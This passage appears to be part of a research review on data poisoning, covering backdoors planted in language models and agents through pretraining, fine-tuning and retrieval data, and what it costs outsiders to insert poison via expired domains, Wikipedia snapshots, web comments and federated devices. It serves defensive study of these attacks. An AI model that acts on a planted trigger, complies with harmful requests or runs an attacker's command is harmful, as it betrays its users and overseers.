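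The tasks largely explain the difference. Language models can already judge a film review, and the edited reviews were correct. Jiao and colleagues chose tasks that the models couldn't do without examples, and their corrupted example was false. They also tested no model with more than 8 billion parameters, so their results don't show whether the largest current models would be misled. Unlike He and colleagues, neither group searched for the most damaging text, so a deliberate attack might need fewer examples than these results suggest.

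Some researchers have tried training models to handle poisoned contexts. In *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2025), an agent learns from its recent actions and rewards while an attacker falsifies the rewards in a set fraction of steps. The agent and the attacker train against each other, so the agent encounters false rewards before deployment.

### When an attacker could reach the examples

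An outsider could plausibly control part of a support set if the user downloads a few pictures of each class from the web. Wang and colleagues give this example but concede that an attacker may have no access to a small set from a trusted source. An altered image is also easier to notice among five images than among millions, so the perturbation budget matters more here than in a large collection.

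Shared pools of examples are easier for an attacker to access. He and colleagues suggest that an attacker could alter reviews of one brand in a database from which a language model retrieves its examples. The attacker wouldn't need to know the model, the prompt's format or the number of examples in it, but couldn't choose which examples the system retrieves.

Controlling a whole class is realistic when users supply their own examples. Someone enrolling in a face-recognition system, for instance, might provide every photograph of their face. An attack like the one Tan and colleagues studied could then help them avoid recognition later, even though they control only a small share of the full support set.

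An attacker who controls the entire support set usually has no reason to make small perturbations. If the classifier serves only the person who supplied the examples, poisoning them damages only that person's results. If it serves other people and nobody checks the examples, the attacker can swap the labels instead. Similarly, someone who writes a whole prompt can ask for the output they want. Altering every image within a small ε makes sense only if the classifier serves someone else who checks the images and labels by eye, such as a company that buys its labelled photographs from a contractor.

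## Experiments on language models: share of the data or number of documents

Developers train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, mostly from the web. In post-training, developers use smaller, more carefully chosen collections to teach it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Outsiders can write web pages but can rarely change the post-training data, so most of these experiments poison pretraining. The attackers write whole documents, so they have no perturbation budget, only a limit on the share or number of documents they can poison.

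### A fixed share of 0.1%

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, were the first to test whether poison from pretraining survives post-training. They pretrained models with between 604 million and 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which the attacker wrote 0.1%, or 100 million tokens. They then trained the models to imitate good answers and to prefer the better of two answers, using only clean data. Separate models tested four goals:

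- The model produces gibberish when the prompt contains a trigger.
- The model repeats its prompt, which may be confidential, when it meets a trigger.
- The model complies with harmful requests that include a trigger.
- The model favours one product over another, or repeats a false fact, for every user and without any trigger.

After post-training, models with the first backdoor answered with gibberish up to 100% of the time when the trigger was present. Those with the second leaked more of their prompts than clean models did under a handcrafted attack, except at the smallest size. The planted preferences also survived. The third backdoor did not survive. Its trigger often made the output incoherent, but poisoned models were no more likely than clean ones to give unsafe answers. Zhang and colleagues counted any measurable difference from a clean model as persistence, so their claim that three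 of the four attacks persisted doesn't mean all three worked reliably.

The gibberish attack worked about as well with 0.01% of the data poisoned as with 0.1%, and its effect was still clear at 0.001%, which is one million tokens.

All the models in the experiment were trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so a poisoned share of 0.001% was always one million tokens. The experiment therefore can't show whether the share or the number of poisoned tokens matters. For a model trained on 10 trillion tokens, an attacker would need 100 million poisoned tokens if the share matters, but still only one million if the number does.

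### The same documents in larger datasets

Souly and colleagues separated the effect of the poisoned share from that of the number of poisoned documents by keeping the number fixed while the dataset grew. They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using a given amount of computation efficiently. They also trained the two smaller models on half and twice that amount of data, which made eight combinations of model and dataset. They trained each combination with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, using three random seeds for each number, for a total of 72 models.

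Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger and several hundred random tokens. To test a model, Souly and colleagues had it continue 300 unfamiliar texts with and without the trigger. They then compared the perplexity of the continuations, which is high for gibberish because random tokens are hard to predict. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, the point at which the text became noticeably worse.

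The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, and the trigger then raised perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents contained 420,000 tokens, only 0.00016% of the data in the largest run.

Larger models can learn more from each example, so the growth in model size might have cancelled out the dilution. The extra runs with the two smaller models help rule this out, because the attack worked about equally well when the same model trained on four times as much clean data. However, a fourfold range is small compared with the gap between these datasets and those of commercial models.

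The two studies agree fairly well on how much poison the gibberish attack needs. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, the threshold was between 168,000 tokens (100 documents) and 420,000 tokens (250 documents). Zhang and colleagues tested 100,000 tokens and one million, and found a clear effect from one million upwards. Their documents had a different format and their models had gone through post-training, so the comparison is only a rough check.

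### Other things that change the count

Souly and colleagues could vary the amount of clean data over a wider range in fine-tuning, in which a developer trains an existing model further on a smaller dataset. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model, to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present. Increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the success rate when the number of poisoned examples stayed the same.

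They saw the same pattern when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public service, using a backdoor that switched its answers from English to German. For datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples, the attack's success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. That is 5% to 9% of the smallest dataset and 0.05% to 0.09% of the largest. A formula they fitted to these results implies that a dataset 100 times larger needs only about five more poisoned examples, but they warn that slightly different data could have produced a different formula.

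The developer's training settings mattered much more. The learning rate controls how far each training step moves the parameters. When Souly and colleagues lowered it to a sixteenth of its highest value, the number of poisoned examples needed to pass 80% rose from 20 to 90. An attacker who doesn't know the learning rate therefore can't know precisely how many poisoned examples they need.

Souly and colleagues also resumed the pretraining of Pythia-6.9B, another open model, and planted the German backdoor with different mixtures of clean and poisoned data. Success depended mostly on the total number of poisoned examples, even when their share ranged from 0.1% to 5%. But the attack needed more poisoned examples when many were in the same batch.

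Souly and colleagues suspect that the attack requires a certain number of parameter updates on poisoned data. Pythia's batches contained 1,024 examples, so 1,024 poisoned examples produce only two updates if they fill half of each poisoned batch, and about ten if they fill a tenth. This requirement is unlikely to hinder a real attacker, whose few hundred documents would normally end up in different batches.

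In a further test, Pythia was trained on batches made up entirely of poison, starting after 35,000, 71,000 or 142,000 clean batches. In each case, the attack took about four poisoned batches to work well. Four batches contain 4,096 examples, far more than 250. The number of poisoned examples needed can therefore stay the same across datasets and still depend heavily on the behaviour being planted and on how the poison is arranged.

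### Whether clean training removes the backdoor

Training usually continues on clean data after a model has learned a backdoor. When Souly and colleagues continued Pythia's pretraining on clean text for at least 1,700 steps, the German backdoor weakened slowly. How quickly it weakened depended on how they had mixed in the poison, but they had too few runs to find a pattern. In the Llama experiments, they put all the poisoned examples at the start of fine-tuning, and the backdoor's success rate was close to zero after 100,000 clean examples.

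They also simulated post-training for the German backdoor by teaching the models to answer German questions in English. This almost eliminated the backdoor in Pythia. About 100 such examples cut the success rate on GPT-3.5-turbo to below 30%.

This test favoured the defender, because the new examples directly corrected the planted behaviour. A developer who doesn't know about a backdoor can't normally choose examples to correct it. However, safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, so it accidentally corrects a backdoor that makes the model comply with them. That may be why this backdoor disappeared in Zhang and colleagues' experiments while the gibberish backdoor survived, but neither group tested the explanation.

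Souly and colleagues didn't post-train their models with the gibberish backdoor, so their result with 250 documents applies to models straight out of pretraining, which few people use. The smallest amount of poison known to have a clear effect after post-training is one million tokens, from an experiment by Zhang and colleagues on models of up to 7 billion parameters. That is about 600 documents of the length Souly and colleagues used.

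### Backdoors that make an agent act

An agent is a model that carries out tasks by using tools or running commands on a computer. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tried to make an agent run a command that would give the attacker control of the user's machine. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then turned the models into agents using only clean data. This post-training ended with reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many solutions to a task and learns from the ones that work.

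The experiments tested two kinds of trigger. One was a rare string that the attacker has to plant where the agent will read it, such as on a web page. The other was ordinary text of a kind found in file paths on the target's computers, so the user's own request can set off the backdoor. The agent attempted each test task 32 times. The table gives the share of tasks on which at least one attempt produced the attacker's command, and the share of all attempts that did. All figures are averages over three training runs.

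| Model size | Ordinary text, any of 32 | Ordinary text, single attempt | Rare string, any of 32 | Rare string, single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

Hu and colleagues emphasise the higher figures because a deployed agent may meet the trigger many times, and the attacker needs to succeed only once. This is reasonable, but the figures come from repeated attempts at the same task. If every attempt had a 1.8% chance of success, 32 attempts would succeed at least once about 44% of the time. The measured rate was only 10.5%, so the successes must have been concentrated in a small number of tasks. An attacker who reached 32 users with different tasks would probably do better than these figures suggest.

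The wording of the poison mattered as much as the trigger. In the runs above, the poisoned documents stated the link between trigger and command in ordinary prose, such as technical notes and forum answers. Hu and colleagues also tried fake conversations in which an assistant responded to the trigger with the command, but these produced much weaker backdoors. In the largest model, the rate of at least one success in 32 attempts was 3.2% when the trigger was ordinary text and about zero when it was the rare string. From fake conversations alone, an evaluator would have concluded that poisoning 0.1% of the data was barely enough to create a backdoor.

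Hu and colleagues also lowered the amount of poison. These are the results for the rare string after all post-training, with one training run for each row:

| Model size | Training tokens | Poisoned documents | Poisoned share | Any of 32 | Single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 100 billion | about 500,000 | 0.1% | 20.0% | 3.96% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | 50,000 | 0.01% | 0.8% | 0.04% |
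| 4 billion | 100 billion | 2,500 | 0.0005% | 1.4% | 0.07% |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 50,000 | 0.025% | 20.8% | 2.24% |
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 50,000 | 0.07% | 0.6% | 0.02% |

Neither the number of poisoned documents nor their share of the data explains these results. With 50,000 poisoned documents, the rate of at least one success in 32 attempts was 0.6%, 20.8% or 0.8%, depending on the model and dataset. The model with the highest rate had neither the largest nor the smallest share of poison. Much of this variation is probably due to chance. Three otherwise identical runs of the largest model at 0.1% gave rates between 3.8% and 20.0%, so a single run at each lower share can't establish a trend.

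With 0.0005% of the data poisoned, the attack still worked occasionally, with a single-attempt success rate of 0.07%, or about one in 1,400. The model never issued the command on the same tasks without the trigger. Saying that poisoning 0.0005% of the data works, without giving the success rate, would be misleading.

In Hu and colleagues' agent study, the attack failed in all five runs with 250 poisoned documents. These runs covered both triggers and models of up to 4 billion parameters. This seems to contradict Souly and colleagues, but the documents in the agent study were much shorter, averaging about 200 tokens. The 250 documents therefore contained only about 50,000 tokens, compared with 420,000 in the gibberish experiments.

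The run with 2,500 documents is a fairer comparison, since it contained about 500,000 poisoned tokens. With similar amounts of poison, the gibberish attack worked reliably, but the agent attack succeeded very rarely. The agent attack required a specific command instead of random text, and it also had to survive post-training, so we can't tell which difference made it harder.

### Planted preferences

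In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) tried to make models favour one company in each of three pairs, such as Boeing over Airbus, without using a trigger. For each pair, they wrote 60 short questions with biased answers, repeated 40 of them many times in the pretraining data, and kept the other 20 for testing. They measured how often the model gave the answer favouring the attacker's company a higher probability than the same answer with the names swapped.

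Their models had between 65 million and 1.3 billion parameters and were trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so at a fixed poisoned share, larger models were trained on more poisoned data. Graf and colleagues report results by share, but their figures also allow a comparison of models trained on almost the same amount of poisoned data. The last column shows how much more often, before post-training, the poisoned model favoured the attacker's company than a clean model of the same size did.

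| Model size | Poisoned share | Poisoned tokens | Change in preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | +9.5 points |
| 709 million | 0.001% | 284,000 | +11.1 points |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | +18.6 points |
| 709 million | 0.01% | 2.8 million | +17.6 points |

In each pair of rows, the poisoned share differs by a factor of ten, but the number of poisoned tokens and the effect are similar. At a poisoned share of 0.001%, the change was 3.0 points for the smaller model and 11.1 for the larger. This suggests that for planted preferences, too, the amount of poison matters more than its share, although model size changed at the same time.

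Instruction tuning, the only form of post-training in this experiment, weakened the preferences, especially in larger models. At a poisoned share of 0.1%, the change in preference fell from 18.6 points to 7.4 in the smallest model and from 19.0 to 2.6 in the largest. With only 20 test questions for each pair of companies, a change of 2.6 points could easily be due to chance.

Hu and colleagues found the opposite trend, with backdoors that grew stronger in larger models after post-training. The variety of the poisoned text may explain the difference. Graf and colleagues repeated 40 short texts. At a poisoned share of 0.1%, the largest model would have seen each text roughly 26,000 times, assuming about 50 tokens per text. Hu and colleagues generated documents on 10,000 topics in 50 styles. Repetition may teach a model particular sentences, while varied documents may teach it a rule that it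 can still apply after post-training.

The format of the text may matter too. Graf and colleagues used questions and answers, which resemble the fake conversations that worked poorly in the agent study. But when they removed the labels marking the question and the answer, the largest model's preference disappeared completely after instruction tuning, so a less conversational format didn't help by itself.

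Triggers provide another explanation. Clean post-training data is unlikely to contain the rare string, so the model isn't trained to respond to it differently, but the data may well contain ordinary questions that call for balanced comparisons. The lack of a trigger can't be the whole explanation, though, because Zhang and colleagues' planted preferences survived post-training in models of up to 7 billion parameters. They planted 100 different comparisons, with 40 questions for each, and this greater variety may have helped.

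The two studies also measured different things. One measured changes in probability, and a small change can disappear after a little retraining. The agent study counted a success if the command appeared once in 32 attempts. Nobody has varied these conditions one at a time, so the results don't show that larger models are generally safer or more vulnerable.

### Documents that a model looks up

An attacker may be able to influence a model's answers without affecting its training. In retrieval-augmented generation, a system searches a database for texts related to the user's question and adds the closest few to the model's prompt. *PoisonedRAG* (2024) describes an attacker who chooses a question and a false answer, then adds texts supporting that answer to the database. The prompt in these experiments instructs the model to answer from the retrieved texts, so a model that follows its instructions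 may repeat false claims from those texts.

Suppose a database contains five million texts and the system retrieves five for each question. If the attacker adds five texts that match the question better than any genuine one, they make up only 0.0001% of the database, but they are the only texts the system retrieves for the model to read. Doubling the database with unrelated texts would halve the attacker's share without changing the answer. A larger database helps only if it contains more genuine texts that match the question closely.

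The attack in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) can succeed by adding a single text that presents the correct answer to a question as outdated. In the simplest version, that text doesn't affect related questions, so the attacker needs a new one for each question. A second version uses a language model to write false background information that can affect related questions too. The number of texts an attacker needs therefore depends much more on how many questions they want to affect than on the size of the database.

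### What ordinary tests reveal

Standard tests of ability didn't reveal the backdoors in pretrained models. When prompts didn't contain the trigger, Zhang and colleagues couldn't use perplexity to distinguish the output of models with the gibberish backdoor from that of clean models. Souly and colleagues' backdoored Pythia model scored within one percentage point of the clean model on each of eight standard tests. In the agent study, the largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on general tests after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for a clean model. After post-training, they were also about as good as a clean model at ordinary command-line tasks.

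Looking for the bad behaviour itself is also unreliable without the trigger, because the agents then produced the attacker's command in at most 0.06% of attempts. Testing with the trigger can also fail if done too early. Straight after pretraining, the largest models responded to the rare string on only 0.4% of tasks, even with 32 attempts at each. They hadn't yet learned to hold a conversation or issue commands in the right format. The backdoor became much more active after the first stage of clean post-training.

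A defender might find a backdoor more easily shortly after the model learns it. Phrases similar to the trigger sometimes set off the German backdoor in Pythia, which would make it easier to find by trial and error, but further clean pretraining made the model respond more selectively to the exact trigger. Preferences without a trigger are easier to find in principle, since anyone can ask the relevant question, but the defender has to think of comparing the two companies involved.

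### Which goals depend on the count

The evidence that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the training data is strongest for attacks that make a model produce gibberish, switch languages or, after poisoned fine-tuning, comply with harmful requests. For attacks that plant preferences, the evidence comes from small models tested before post-training. Attacks on retrieval depend on the number of matching texts, but they don't involve training.

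The agent experiments are too noisy to show whether the share or the number of poisoned documents matters more for harmful commands, and Zhang and colleagues tested prompt theft at only one share and one dataset size. No experiment in this section shows a planted behaviour that depends mainly on the poisoned share. The share does affect the gradual loss of general quality that Halder and colleagues measured, but that is a different kind of damage.

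These pretraining experiments were all much smaller than the training runs of the largest commercial models. The largest experiment used a model with 13 billion parameters and 260 billion tokens of data, and the attack aimed only to make the model produce gibberish. In a dataset of 10 trillion tokens, the same 250 documents would make up about 0.000004% of the data, a share nearly 40 times smaller than in that experiment. Hu and colleagues expect larger agents to be at least as vulnerable as theirs, but their largest model had only 4 billion parameters. They also point out that many developers now add a phase of high-quality data between pretraining and post-training, and nobody knows how well a backdoor would survive it.

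## Measurements of how much outsiders can insert into training data

In most poisoning experiments, the researchers put the poison into the training data themselves, so the success rate measures how often an attack works once the poison is in place. A real attacker also has to get the poison into the data. If 250 documents always plant a backdoor but an outsider has only a 1% chance of getting that many into the dataset, the attack succeeds 1% of the time.

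Getting documents into the training data may be the hardest part of a poisoning attack, because an outsider can't choose which pages a developer collects or change the filters. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) points out that hundreds of papers assume the attacker can alter the training data and then study the attack's damage, its stealth or defences against it. In a 2023 talk on this work, with the same title, Carlini criticises machine-learning research for often studying an attack's potential impact without asking whether anyone could carry it out.

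### Buying expired web addresses

Many large image datasets are only lists of web addresses and captions, so users have to download the images themselves. LAION-5B, for example, lists five billion images, which would take up several hundred terabytes. Publishing only the list also avoids some privacy and copyright problems.

The image at an address can change after the maintainers compile the list. If a website's owner stops paying for its domain name, someone else can buy the name and serve different images. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because later users don't see what the maintainers saw. The attacker has no limit on perturbation size, since the new image can be anything, but can't change the caption.

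In 2022, Carlini and colleagues checked which domains in ten datasets had expired and were for sale. The table shows five of these datasets. The last column is each dataset's size multiplied by the minimum share that $1,000 would buy.

| Dataset and year | Images listed | On expired domains | Share for $1,000 | Images for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig, 2010 | 60,000 | 6.48% | 0.32% | about 190 |
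| CC-3M, 2018 | 3.3 million | 1.04% | 0.08% | about 2,600 |
| LAION-400M, 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | 0.05% | about 200,000 |
| COYO-700M, 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | 0.10% | about 750,000 |
| LAION-2B-en, 2022 | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | 0.01% | about 230,000 |

For the same money, an attacker could have controlled a larger share of PubFig than of LAION-2B-en, but about a thousandth as many images. For $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M. In LAION-400M, that is about 41,000 images, at roughly 0.15 cents each.

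These prices are for an attacker who buys whichever domains offer the most images per dollar and accepts their captions. Carlini and colleagues also tested a targeted attack, which needs particular captions. They found suitable captions in LAION-400M on domains that cost at most $1,000 in total, replaced 1,000 images (0.00025% of the dataset) in their own copy, and trained a model on it. The attack changed the model's classification of a chosen image 60% of the time. In a second test, it made a safety filter flag a chosen image as explicit more than 90% of the time. This is stronger evidence than a success rate or a price alone, because an attacker could have afforded the images that made the attack work.

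The attack affects only people who download the images after the domain changes hands. To find out whether anyone was still downloading them, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains per dataset and recorded the incoming requests. They counted more than 800 downloads, even with strict rules to exclude ordinary web crawlers.

Carlini and colleagues also looked for signs that someone had already used this attack, but found none. In CC-3M, the only domain that fitted the pattern belonged to a company that returned advertisements in place of the images. The search of LAION-400M was less conclusive because about 183 million of its images had changed between the dataset's release and August 2022, and they investigated only a few thousand of the affected domains. A small attack could easily have escaped notice among the harmless changes.

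Harmless changes also cause the main defence to discard usable images. In this defence, a maintainer publishes a cryptographic hash of each image, a short code that changes if the file changes at all. The user's download program then discards any image whose hash doesn't match. Carlini and colleagues reported that the maintainers of six datasets, including LAION-400M and CC-3M, had added these hashes after their warning. They also added an optional hash check to the program that made about three quarters of the requests to their domains.

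The check stops split-view poisoning completely if the maintainers computed the hashes before the attack. But it also rejects images that a website has only resized or recompressed. Of CC-3M's 3.3 million original images, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A user who turned on the check would lose 1.8 million images, nearly all of them probably harmless. Three large datasets released after the first version of the paper still had no hashes.

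### Editing Wikipedia before a snapshot

Developers who train on Wikipedia normally use one of the complete copies, or snapshots, that it publishes twice a month. Editors often revert vandalism within minutes, but if the snapshot process copies an article before they revert a bad edit, the edit stays in that snapshot. Carlini and colleagues found that an outsider could usually predict to within about 30 minutes when the process would reach a particular article. They call timing a malicious edit to land just before the copy frontrunning.

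They estimated its success rate without making any edits. A malicious edit fails if it comes too late for the snapshot or if someone reverts it first. Using 18 months of edit history, they found that about 32% of reverts took more than an hour. After allowing for errors in predicting the snapshot time, they calculated that 6.5% of malicious edits would get into the snapshot if the attacker chose the best moment.

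The 6.5% figure makes most sense as the chance that a single edit succeeds. Carlini and colleagues describe it as the share of Wikipedia an attacker could poison, but that would mean trying to edit every article, and they acknowledge that rate limits and bans would probably prevent it. At a 6.5% success rate, an attacker would need about 3,850 edits to poison 250 articles. The calculation uses cautious assumptions about timing and allows only one attempt per article, so a persistent attacker might do better on a few chosen articles. But thousands of similar edits would probably attract attention, and editors might then revert them faster than usual.

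Across 35 other language editions of Wikipedia, the estimated success rate ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. Smaller editions often have more predictable snapshots.

An attacker's gain also depends on how much of a model's training data comes from Wikipedia. Wikipedia supplied over 75% of the words used to train BERT, an early language model. In Dolma 3, a recent open collection of training text, it makes up only 0.067% of the documents, according to Graf and colleagues. If an attacker poisoned 6.5% of Wikipedia's articles, the poisoned articles would make up about 0.004% of the documents in Dolma 3, which could still be a large number.

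Carlini and colleagues suggested copying the articles in random order, or holding back each snapshot while trusted editors correct it. They estimate that editors would catch about 90% of bad edits within a day, compared with 50% within five minutes. They notified Wikipedia but don't report that it adopted either change.

### Comments that reach the training data

Most text for training language models comes from ordinary web pages, and many sites let visitors post comments on them. Graf and colleagues estimated how often a planted comment would reach a training set. Their method, HalfLife, multiplies three probabilities:

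P(included) = P(page takes comments) × P(comment extracted, if posted) × P(page passes the filters, if extracted)

They measured each one as follows:

1. They searched 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for signs of a comment system and found them on 3.4%.
2. In stored copies of these pages, they replaced real comments with short questions and biased answers. They then ran a program that extracts the main text and discards menus and other clutter. The planted comment survived in 71.9% of cases.
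3. They applied the filters used for Dolma 3 to the extracted pages, and 5.5% passed.

For a million pages, this gives:

| Step | Pages remaining |
|---|---|
| Pages in the sample | 1,000,000 |
| With comments | 34,000 |
| Planted comment survives text extraction | about 24,400 |
| Passes rules on length, repetition and similar features | about 7,000 |
| Passes the English-language filter | about 2,800 |
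| Passes the quality filter | about 1,340 |

The chance of inclusion is therefore about 0.13%. The filters remove most of the poisoned pages, but they also remove most pages with ordinary comments, only 7.2% of which pass. They assess whole documents, so a comment of about 38 words may have little effect on whether a page passes. If clean pages in general pass about as often, filtering greatly reduces the number of poisoned documents but hardly changes their share of the training data. That would still help against attacks that depend on the number of poisoned documents.

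Graf and colleagues also tested whether an attacker could make a comment more likely to survive the filters. They had a language model rewrite comments over several rounds, using feedback from the filters, but this didn't significantly increase survival. Choosing better pages might help more, but they didn't test this.

### How many attempts an attacker needs

If each attempt has a probability p of reaching the training set, an attacker who wants n poisoned documents needs about n/p attempts. For the 250 documents that planted the gibberish backdoor, this gives

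250 / 0.0013 ≈ 190,000 pages

Most of these pages have no comment section, so the attacker wouldn't post on them. Among pages with comments, the chance of inclusion is 0.719 × 0.055, or about 4%, so the attacker would have to post about 6,300 comments.

In a separate count of 372,883 pages with comments, Graf and colleagues found that about 23% accepted posts without an account. An attacker limited to such pages would have to search about 820,000 pages, which is still within the range of 100,000 to a million that they consider feasible with automated commenting.

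The three probabilities can be multiplied even if the stages aren't independent, because each probability applies only to pages that passed the previous stage. But n/p is only an average. If the attempts were independent, 190,000 of them would give the attacker about an even chance of reaching 250 documents, and about 215,000 would make success likely. The outcomes are probably linked, though. WordPress, a common website program, runs on 85% of the pages with comments, so one improvement to its spam protection could block thousands of attempts.

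The estimate also relies on simulation, because posting on real sites could have harmed people. Graf and colleagues posted comments only on their own test copies of WordPress, set to accept anonymous comments. Their 0.13% doesn't account for comments that a spam filter would block or a moderator would delete before a crawler arrives. They also started with pages already in Common Crawl, while a real attacker can't be sure that a crawler will return to a page after the comment appears. These omissions make the estimate too high. A developer that filters its training data differently could get a higher or lower figure.

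The 0.13% is also hard to combine with the 250-document threshold, because those documents had about 1,680 tokens each and a planted comment had about 50. If the total amount of poisoned text matters, an attacker would need about 8,400 comments in the training data, which would take more than six million pages. Longer comments would reduce this number, but they might pass the filters at a different rate. Gibberish may also fail filters that fluent questions and answers pass. So 190,000 pages is a rough estimate of the effort needed to insert 250 short texts, and it doesn't show that those texts would plant a backdoor.

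### Advertisements and rewritten text

Anyone can pay an advertising network to put text on many websites, but Graf and colleagues found no text advertisements in more than a million advertising spaces in Common Crawl. About 93% of the spaces were empty, because an advertisement usually loads only when a browser runs the page's code, and Common Crawl saves the page before that happens.

They then loaded 10,000 pages in a full browser. Most advertisements appeared in separate frames, whose contents the crawler couldn't read as part of the page. Some advertising spaces contained readable text, but none of it came from an advertiser. If p is practically zero, buying more advertisements doesn't help.

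Developers can also have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. Graf and colleagues planted four kinds of poison in pages that had passed the filters and asked GPT-4o-mini to rewrite each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia. The last column divides the earlier 190,000 pages by the survival rate:

| Planted text | Survived rewriting | Pages needed for 250 documents |
|---|---|---|
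| Claim that one company is better | 65.3% | about 290,000 |
| Trigger for harmful answers | 6.7% | about 2.8 million |
| Trigger followed by gibberish | 1.2% | about 16 million |
| Trigger followed by a repeated prompt | 1.0% | about 19 million |

These page counts assume that a developer rewrites every page and that all four kinds pass the earlier steps equally often. The harmful answers survived rewriting in 70% of cases, but without the trigger they can't teach a model to respond to it. Rewriting therefore works well against strange strings but badly against false claims in ordinary prose. This favours attackers who want to spread an opinion, although instruction tuning weakened planted preferences in Graf and colleagues' models.

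### Compromised devices in federated learning

In federated learning, many devices train a shared model without sending their data to a central server. The server sends the current model to a small selection of devices, each device trains it on its own data, and the server averages the changes they send back. Google uses this method for word prediction in Gboard, its phone keyboard.

An attacker who controls some of the devices can poison the model. In data poisoning, the attacker changes only the data on a device. In model poisoning, the attacker breaks into the device's software and can send the server any model update.

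Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, compared the shares of compromised devices assumed in earlier papers with what they considered feasible. They looked at attacks that try to lower the model's overall accuracy. The last two columns apply each share to Gboard's roughly one billion installations and to their price of about $25 for a cheap phone:

| Assumption | Compromised share | Phones | Cost of buying them |
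|---|---|---|---|
| Typical earlier attack papers | up to 25% | 250 million | $6.25 billion |
| Feasible for data poisoning | up to 0.1% | 1 million | $25 million |
| Feasible for model poisoning | up to 0.01% | 100,000 | $2.5 million |

Some papers on defences assume that an attacker controls up to half of the devices. An attacker who took over other people's phones would have to avoid security software and keep up with changes to the app. Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that someone with that much control could make money more easily by stealing passwords or committing fraud.

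The feasible shares are expert judgements based on surveys of the field and a workshop discussion, so they are weaker evidence than a count of expired domains. Two of the four researchers worked at Google, so they probably knew these systems well but also had an interest in the systems' reputation. The researchers also assume that the service can keep out large numbers of fake devices. If it can't, an attacker doesn't need to buy or break into real phones.

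At these shares, attacks did much less damage than earlier papers had suggested. With ordinary averaging, data poisoning on 0.1% of devices lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 86.6% to 85.1%, and model poisoning on 0.01% lowered it to 82.9%. On a dataset of shopping records, data poisoning lowered accuracy by 0.1 percentage points and model poisoning by 9, so model poisoning could still do noticeable harm. The results for handwritten characters are unclear, because Shejwalkar and colleagues give losses of 2 and 10 points in one place and about 5 and 2 in another.

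Attacks did less damage mainly because the server rarely selected a compromised device. If 0.01% of devices are compromised and the server picks 50 at random, the chance of including at least one is 0.5% per round. If 25% are compromised, it is almost certain. But Shejwalkar and colleagues note that real systems may select up to 5,000 devices at a time, which would raise the 0.5% chance to 39%. Within the small range of selection sizes they tested, larger selections strengthened model poisoning when the server used ordinary averaging.

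The reported accuracy is the highest that the model reaches in any training round, which also makes unprotected systems look safer. A model that reaches 80% and then collapses still counts as 80% accurate. This measure is reasonable if the developer notices the collapse and goes back to an earlier version.

The evidence for simple defences is stronger. When the server limited the size of each device's change, attacks at the feasible shares reduced accuracy by at most about one percentage point on all three datasets. Even with 1% of devices compromised, accuracy fell by less than one point in most tests. More complicated defences offered little extra protection.

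These results don't apply to backdoors, which can leave overall accuracy almost unchanged. Shejwalkar and colleagues cite earlier work in which a single compromised device made a model misclassify a chosen image every time under ordinary averaging. They also acknowledge that changing labels alone can plant a backdoor despite current defences.

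## Surveys of practitioners and records of real attacks

Outsiders can alter data from the open web through expired domains and comment sections. But many companies train on their own data, and the most direct way to learn who can access that data is to ask the people who work with it.

### What outsiders can access

*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 271 people who worked on AI in industry. The researchers recruited them between April and July 2023 through social media, personal contacts, LinkedIn messages and Slack groups for machine-learning engineers. They did not pay participants, and they excluded people who only used tools such as ChatGPT. Participants answered an anonymous questionnaire about one project, which they chose themselves if they had several. It covered whether third parties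 could access the project's training data, model parameters, test data and outputs, how many queries an outsider could send, and how much of the data came from public sources.

Among participants, 71.6% said outsiders had no access to their training data, and only 6.6% (18 people) said third parties could access it. 4.7% also accepted inputs from third parties, which a backdoor attack requires.

White-box evasion was possible against 4.1% of the projects and black-box evasion against 34.6%. A further 7.4% accepted inputs from outsiders but showed them no output, so an attacker would need a transfer attack. The 4.1% may understate how much attackers can learn about a model, because 48.1% of participants fine-tuned a model that someone else had trained. If the original is public, an attacker can use it as the substitute model in a transfer attack. Someone who poisons the original model doesn't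 need access to the company's data.

Grosse and colleagues compared the number of queries that participants allowed with the number that 11 papers on black-box evasion had needed:

| Queries | Papers | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 36.5% |
| Fewer than 100 | 2 | 15.5% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 8 | 4.8% |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 1 | 7.4% |
| More than 100,000 | 0 | 1.1% |
| Unlimited | – | 15.6% |
| No reply | – | 19.1% |

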